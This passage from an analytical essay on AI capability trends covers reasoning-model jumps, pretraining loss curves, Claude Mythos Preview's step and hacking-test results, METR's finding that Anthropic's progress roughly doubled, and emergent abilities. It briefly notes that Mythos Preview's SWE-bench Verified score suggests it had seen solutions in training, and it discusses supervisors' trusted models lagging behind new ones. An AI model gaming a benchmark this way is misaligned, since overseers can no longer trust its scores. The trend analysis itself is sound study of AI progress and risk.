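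The estimates describe much the same history but divide it differently. The December estimate fits a continuous line, with one change in slope, to a single sequence of record holders. Such a line cannot show a sudden jump, so it has to start rising early and steeply to account for one. This is probably why the estimate puts the change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released any reasoning model. The jump is then included in the 15 points a year. The September estimate gives reasoning models a separate line, so the jump appears as a gap between the two lines and leaves the slope at 14 points a year.

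The slower rates differ because they cover different periods. The December data go back to late 2021 and include the steep rise to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rate of 6 points a year covers the period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the record score barely rose in the first year of that period.

We can also estimate the size of the jump from the September scores. Straight lines through the two series are about 4.7 points apart on September 12, 2024, when o1-mini came out, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. The gap then widens by almost 8 points a year, so the faster pace adds as much as the jump within about seven months. By June 2026 the lines are 18 points apart, and the faster pace accounts for 13.5 of those points.

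This calculation extends the slower trend line well past the last model on it. Companies put most of their effort into reasoning models after 2024, so nobody knows how good non-reasoning models would have become with the same effort.

The pattern also varies across companies. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued in late 2026 on a running comment thread (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. OpenAI held the record for most of the following year, so the industry's trend matched its own. On this account, Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale reasoning training then.

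The public scores mostly support this. From Claude 2 in July 2023 to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, Anthropic's best score rose by about 11.5 points a year. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then gained 7.5 points in four months, about twice the earlier pace. From there to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the best score rose by only about 9 points a year. Over the next eight months it rose by 15.5 points, a pace of 22 a year. So Anthropic made a jump in early 2025, but the faster trend didn't follow for more than half a year. Each of these rates depends on a few models whose scores are uncertain by a point or more.

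### What the loss curves add

Comparing a model's benchmark scores with its pretraining loss shows roughly which stage of training a gain came from, because the loss reflects only the first stage, while the scores reflect everything the company does to the model. Outsiders could not make this comparison for the leading models until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss curves.

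*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures them on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These losses are low because code is fairly predictable. At a loss of 0.91, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely continuations.

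Anthropic replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's losses and scored both companies' models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table shows those figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news digest, next to Epoch AI's public scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

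| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses can be compared only within a company. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models span 10 points with no real change in loss, and most of that gain came with the move to reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

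GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows the effect of improving pretraining instead. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on OpenAI's account of building the model, quotes the company's convention that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number would be tenfold. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the AECI. That was a smaller gain than o1's, which had already scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in loss. o3, released seven weeks after GPT-4.5, beat it by 12 points.

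Better pretraining may still be worth the money. GPT-4.5 had no long reasoning training and o3 did, so comparing them shows which of the two investments produced the larger gain at the time, but not what they would have achieved together. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the stages as complementary, with pretraining supplying knowledge and later training letting the model use it. Pachocki similarly regards later methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

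After o1, OpenAI's models kept improving faster than the pace of pretraining. If reinforcement learning only released ability that was already there, we might expect one large jump and then a return to that pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the published perplexity curve as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, and more than 10 of those points came after o1. If all this ability was already in the pretrained models, companies needed several rounds of training to bring it out.

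The flatness of the loss curve may be exaggerated. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new pieces are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss per piece as a worse one. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. These problems matter little for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share a tokenizer and have nearly identical losses.

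A study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allows a cleaner comparison because outsiders can measure every loss in the same way. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from two things, the loss L of the underlying pretrained model and the release date t:

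$$\text{ECI} \approx a - bL + ct$$

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have equally good pretraining and one came out a year later, the later one should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes OpenAI's choice of code less of a concern.

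For open-weight models, the faster trend seems to come from steady gains in pretraining and roughly equal gains from everything else. Until the end of 2025, OpenAI relied much more heavily on the stages after pretraining.

Loss cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because both come after pretraining. Two pairs of open-weight models in Epoch AI's data provide some evidence. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of the same large Qwen3 model, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same pretrained model and answers directly. But two months after R1, DeepSeek released an updated V3, trained with some of the techniques developed for R1, that closed 60% of the gap while still answering directly. Long reasoning clearly helps,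 but some of the gain from the new training remains when a model answers directly.

### Was it a discontinuity?

The old trend of about 6 points a year would have reached o1's score in April 2026, about 16 months later than o1 did. That lead is noticeable but modest, and far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, however, concerns jumps relative to inputs. Relative to total training computation, reasoning models look much more like a jump. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and by its own later figures the extra training took about 147,000 hours of processor time, or about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for V3. Ho and colleagues' estimate for Meta's models implies that ten times the pretraining computation adds roughly 9 ECI points, and that 5% more would have added about 0.2. R1 gained 6.6 points, about as much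 as DeepSeek could have expected from five times the pretraining.

The change looks smoother when measured in other ways. R1 uses far more computation per answer than V3 because it writes thousands of words of reasoning for a hard problem. OpenAI and others had also worked on reasoning for years before o1, and outsiders can't tell how much research that took. When OpenAI plotted o1's mathematics score against the computation used for reinforcement learning, the score rose steadily each time the computation was multiplied. The improvement would have surprised a developer who tracked only total training computation, but not one who knew about the method and had watched that curve.

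The small budget also helps explain why fast progress continued after the jump. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training computation for o3 as for o1. A company can multiply a tiny budget by ten several times without outsiders noticing, but it can't keep doing so once the budget matches the one for pretraining. By July 2025, xAI was reporting that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

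Progress did not slow soon afterwards, as it should have if easy growth in that budget had been the only cause of the faster trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose at about 15 points a year.

Pretraining seems to account for more of OpenAI's recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research at once. The ECI can therefore rise in a straight line even as the source of progress changes, with reinforcement learning providing most of it in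 2025 and pretraining contributing much more in 2026.

Larger training runs explain little of the rise in the ECI record since GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵. A fivefold increase would add about 6 ECI points at the rate above, but the record has risen by 36, so most of the difference must come from better methods.

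Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would tolerate a surprise if it is not too large, too frequent or too general. Reasoning models meet the size condition fairly well, because there were intermediate models. The early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024 solved about 45% of the competition problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for the full o1. Reasoning models meet the generality condition less well, since the gains covered mathematics, science and programming, though apparently not every kind of work. Frequency is harder to judge, because this was the only change of its kind between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, and one case is little evidence of how soon to expect another.

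The change also confirmed Shah and colleagues' worry that better fine-tuning could suddenly improve models already in public use. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model from 2024 on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. The model then solved 73% of the AIME problems, almost matching o1. Testing that Qwen model when it came out would have revealed little about what it could do four months later.

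In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI laws then being written in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China also largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs.

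## Did the models of 2026 rise above the trend?

The best candidate for an unusually large step in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as a larger jump than most earlier releases. It was about half a year ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models, but probably only a month or two ahead of the trend for all companies' models. The more lasting change is that Anthropic's models have kept improving at roughly twice their earlier pace.

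### The bend in Anthropic's line

Anthropic measured the step on the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, using scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To see whether the pace had changed, it plotted its models' scores against time, keeping only the models that beat all of its earlier ones. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

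Anthropic did this with one breakpoint for each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. An independent post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, lists the slopes that give the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (AECI points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
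| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving from the first breakpoint to the second barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. The later line covers four and a half months with the first breakpoint but only two with the second. Over those two months, the slope depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so any error in either score directly affects the slope. The ratio of 4.3 therefore reflects little more than that gap.

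Anthropic cautioned that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could measure its score precisely, and that the error bars are large. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic tried removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

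### Eight months of progress, or five months ahead?

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the steepest of these slopes, 67.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 61 days before Mythos Preview was announced. At that slope, 61 days add 11.3 points, which would have taken 8.6 months at the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year.

That is the size of the step in months of earlier progress. To find how far ahead of the trend the model was, we have to subtract the two months that had passed anyway, as in AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities:

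$$\frac{11.3}{15.7}\times 12 - 2.0 \approx 6.6 \text{ months ahead}$$

The post also reads the scores off Anthropic's graph, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Those 8 points equal 6.1 months of earlier progress, which would put Mythos Preview 4.1 months ahead. The post has no firm explanation for why the two methods differ, but suggests that the graph reading may be off. Another possible reason is that the fitted line doesn't pass through Opus 4.6's score. *How good is Mythos?*, another independent analysis, extended the line through Anthropic's earlier scores and found Mythos Preview to be five to seven months ahead. The estimates therefore run from about four to seven months. The same model can be described as both "eight months of progress" and "five months ahead" without contradiction.

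*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also calculates that if the new pace continued, time horizons would double about every month, from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview to more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The post treats this as unlikely and Mythos Preview as a probable outlier. METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours, though on tasks that were probably harder.

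### A large step for Anthropic, a small one for the frontier

Anthropic's graph compares Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models. To compare it with models from all developers, *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score on the public ECI in three ways.

| Method | Estimated public ECI | Months ahead of the all-company trend |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores on the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
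| The same, with some benchmarks replaced or added | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

All three estimates are far below five months, mainly because OpenAI's models had been ahead of Anthropic's. Mythos Preview scored only 2 or 3 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the previous record holder, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached about the same level as Mythos Preview sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. Gemini 3 Pro was a similar case in 2025.

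Even the lead of one or two months may come from the choice of dates. The analysis dates other models by their general release but dates Mythos Preview, which had none, by its announcement. Companies often give a few customers a look at a model weeks before everyone can use it, so the different dating makes Mythos Preview look earlier than it would otherwise.

The lead also varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the model was about three months ahead of the trend. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it raised the record for answering without web search from 46.4% to 56.8%, about 1.2 months ahead of the trend. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied computer tasks, it scored 82%, slightly behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%.

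Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of the trend, is the most striking result but also the least trustworthy. OpenAI had earlier examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious flaws in 82, such as tests that required a function name missing from the instructions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them, which is hard to do without having seen the solutions in training. Anthropic maintained that memorization was not the main reason for the improvement.

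Knowing where other companies' models stood was not much help to the people supervising the model at Anthropic. Their best earlier model was Opus 4.6, and the new one was about 6 points above it on the public scale. That step was nearly twice Anthropic's average, but Anthropic had dealt with a larger one once before, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Hacking ability

Anthropic's tests showed a wide gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In CyberGym, a model gets a short description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 on 67%. In a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

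The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Opus 4.6 never finished, but reached step 28 in its best attempt. None of the models completed a harder simulation. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

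The same analysis pools the available hacking tests and puts Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead. In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI instead found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not tell how much the ability to find flaws had improved in practice. The tests probably explain part of the disagreement. A model can do well on CyberGym by triggering a flaw, which is easier than using it to take control of a computer.

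### Back to the old line, and up again

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line. This is a clue to why Mythos Preview was so good. A general improvement in training methods should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late for that model, whereas an advantage from size would have been limited to the larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos Preview.

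Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret because competitors could use them. Both accounts could be true if the research was about how to train larger models well. The long-run trend in training computation would predict roughly 10²⁷ operations for the biggest models of early 2026. If Greenblatt's guess is right, Mythos Preview may have been an ordinary increase in scale, and the models around it were small for their time.

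On the public index, the later models stayed close to the industry's trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone in June. It was about three weeks ahead of a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises by 14 points a year. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within about two points of that line.

Anthropic's smaller models caught up with the trend of its Mythos models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew a graph of AECI scores that METR published in November. Opus 5.5, released in September, lies near the line through the Mythos models. The other models' scores have been rising by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that the smaller models caught up partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

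### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn there were enough new models to check whether the bend had lasted. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use. METR published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results:

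| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace. METR, which also draws on other evidence, judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

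The main estimate is close to 1.86, the lowest of the ratios that Anthropic calculated in April. Seven months and several models later, the bend was still there, but the ratio was far below the 4.3 that came from comparing two models.

METR's reported explanations for the lower figure for all developers are that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A company that starts from behind can also speed up a great deal without changing the industry's pace. The lower figure is consistent with the public index, where the record has risen only slightly faster since GPT-5 than before.

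Readers can't check much of this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy, which makes recent slopes harder to measure. The estimate of 1.9 is still much better evidence than the April ratios, because it covers a full year and includes models that Anthropic has not released.

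### One large step, or ordinary steps taken faster?

Two quite different histories could put the models of 2026 above Anthropic's old line. In the first, Mythos Preview adds a fixed amount J and the old pace continues. In the second, the pace itself increases by c points a year from some date t₀:

$$\text{jump: } y = a + bt + J \qquad\qquad \text{faster pace: } y = a + bt + c\,(t - t_0)$$

After a one-time jump, new models stay the same distance above the old trend line, but if progress has sped up, the gap keeps growing.

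Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models, taken alone, could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace. Internal models in METR's data rule that out, because they keep rising further above the old trend line. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with a faster pace is still possible. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, which matched the graph quite well. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell which account is right.

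The sizes of the public steps support the second history. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best ECI score rose in seven steps that averaged 3.4 points, about three months apart. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, it rose in four steps that averaged 3.1 points, about seven weeks apart. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled because the steps came about twice as often, while their size stayed about the same.

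This public sequence leaves out the step to Mythos Preview, however. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of it in February, before customers had Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. The people supervising Anthropic's models therefore saw most of the capability gain that customers got in three steps, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, in a single step to Mythos Preview.

A doubled pace also widens the capability gap left by a missed release. If a company needs four months to trust a model, its trusted supervisor is about 5 AECI points behind at the old pace of 15.5 points a year, and nearly 10 points behind at 29 points a year. The 10-point lag is larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

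### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR thinks most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, comes from AI doing AI research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up.

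Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. The people behind the main advances told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped much. Staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result by itself, but the company investigated and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The two conclusions are compatible, since METR also thinks that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The cause would then have changed during the year while the slope stayed about the same.

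If Anthropic was late to large-scale reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, AI assistance may explain little of the speed-up. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak. If AI assistance had since added to the gains from reasoning training, the frontier might be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't moving that fast.

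METR's interviews give some support to other causes. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in its report mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors, according to dprkay. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted but that METR labeled a non-AI factor.

One answer to the puzzle of the steady slope is that AI had to do more and more just to keep it steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and from more training computation, and their growth rates add up:

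$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{methods}} + g_{\text{computation}}$$

For the overall rate of progress to double while computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose methods and computation each used to contribute 1 unit. The total has to rise from 2 to 4, so the contribution from methods has to rise from 1 to 3. If computation contributed only half as much as methods, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

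Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI help doesn't provide more of it. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so methods improve in proportion to the square root of each. Improving them 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Good ideas also get used up sooner, so the amount of help needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is a tenfold increase in labor, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

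In April, Anthropic estimated that a much larger speed-up was needed. Its staff reported a speed-up of about four times, and the company calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40 times. In Cotra's framework, this implies that labor matters much less than experiments do, with an exponent of about 0.25 to 0.3 instead of 0.5. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which estimate is right. If Anthropic's April figure is correct, AI could hardly be responsible for most of a doubling, unless staff now greatly underestimate how much it helps.

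Anthropic's position has since changed. Its public risk report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

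So far AI has sped up people's work without replacing them. METR reports that models can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

In the growth model from the first section, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether extra research effort produces improvements faster than new ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He considers the second somewhat stronger, because a doubling without extra growth in computation counts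 against the view that experiments hold everything back, though computing power could still become the bottleneck later. The third looks only slightly stronger. He concludes that METR's findings make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, but that it "could go either way".

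## Do particular abilities arrive suddenly while averages rise smoothly?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of tests, so a single ability can change abruptly between two models and barely move the index. Abilities do sometimes seem to arrive suddenly. In the best-known cases, the scoring rule and the gaps between the models tested explain much of the suddenness, but not all of it. Averages over many tasks have been easier to predict. In 2026, AI went from a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof within about three months, while the general indices rose by only a few points.

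### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Scores on such an ability stay near chance until training reaches a certain scale, then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from small models' scores would not have predicted it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. On the academic exam MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much clearly beat chance. Some techniques also worked only at scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat asking for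 the answer directly only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the training computation. Wei and colleagues concluded that the tasks models still fail are the most likely to show the next sudden improvement.

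### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, then

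$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{L}$$

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by 15 points from each row to the next. For a ten-token answer, going from 50% to 65% per token adds about 1 point to the score, but going from 80% to 95% raises it from about 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily while its score stays flat and then rises sharply. Small tests can make the change look even more sudden, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will probably score zero on 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether.

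Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but their predictions held up well when they tested the GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jumps became smooth improvement. Testing on many more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

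They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which gives a model credit for putting a high probability on the right option even if it favors a wrong one. The team also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

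Wide gaps between the sizes of the models tested can also make progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats an example from Ganguli and colleagues, in which accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.2 when the model roughly doubled in size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and by 3.8 when it grew about thirteenfold from 13 to 175 billion. Relative to the increase in size, progress was therefore slower across the apparent jump than before it. Testing a few models of intermediate size would probably have shown a gradual rise.

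### When only the whole answer counts

One objection to partial credit is that people often need the whole answer to be right. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that writes 2724 gets most of the partial credit because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. A program with one bad line may also fail to run.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept this reply, though it weakens their own case for continuity. They point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities by watching people use it, and people use it for tasks it can complete. They also suspect that researchers tend to find the score that makes an ability's growth look smooth only after the ability has surprised them. It isn't clear that anyone can predict the all-or-nothing score from the smooth one.

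Berti and colleagues make a narrower criticism of the BIG-Bench analysis. Part of that analysis divided a model family's total improvement by the typical improvement between neighboring sizes, and counted an ability as emergent only if the result exceeded 100. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

A supervisor can still use a smooth score to see that an ability is developing, and the all-or-nothing score to see when it begins to matter.

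### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some abilities still jump when measured with smooth metrics. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including translation from French to English. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested three models of different sizes at many points during training. Scores on MMLU stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The Brier score, a smooth metric, began to improve at the same point. This threshold was nearly the same for all three models.

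A developer could watch for such a threshold, but only for abilities that come from pretraining, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have very different abilities despite nearly identical losses.

Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text used for training. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule can't have caused it.

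*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that combines parts of both views. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small ones, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained a single model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

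The team got a similar result with a real language model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and trained them further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, nearly all the copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them answered in the required format. The split at 10% also showed up in the loss.

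Nobody has repeated this with frontier models because training even one costs so much. If frontier models behave the same way, two training runs with the same recipe could produce one model that has a particular ability and one that doesn't, and researchers could use smaller models to predict only the odds that a run produces the ability.

This may also explain why large surveys of models show no jumps. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks and, according to Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any benchmark. An average over many models can rise smoothly even if each model either has the ability or lacks it.

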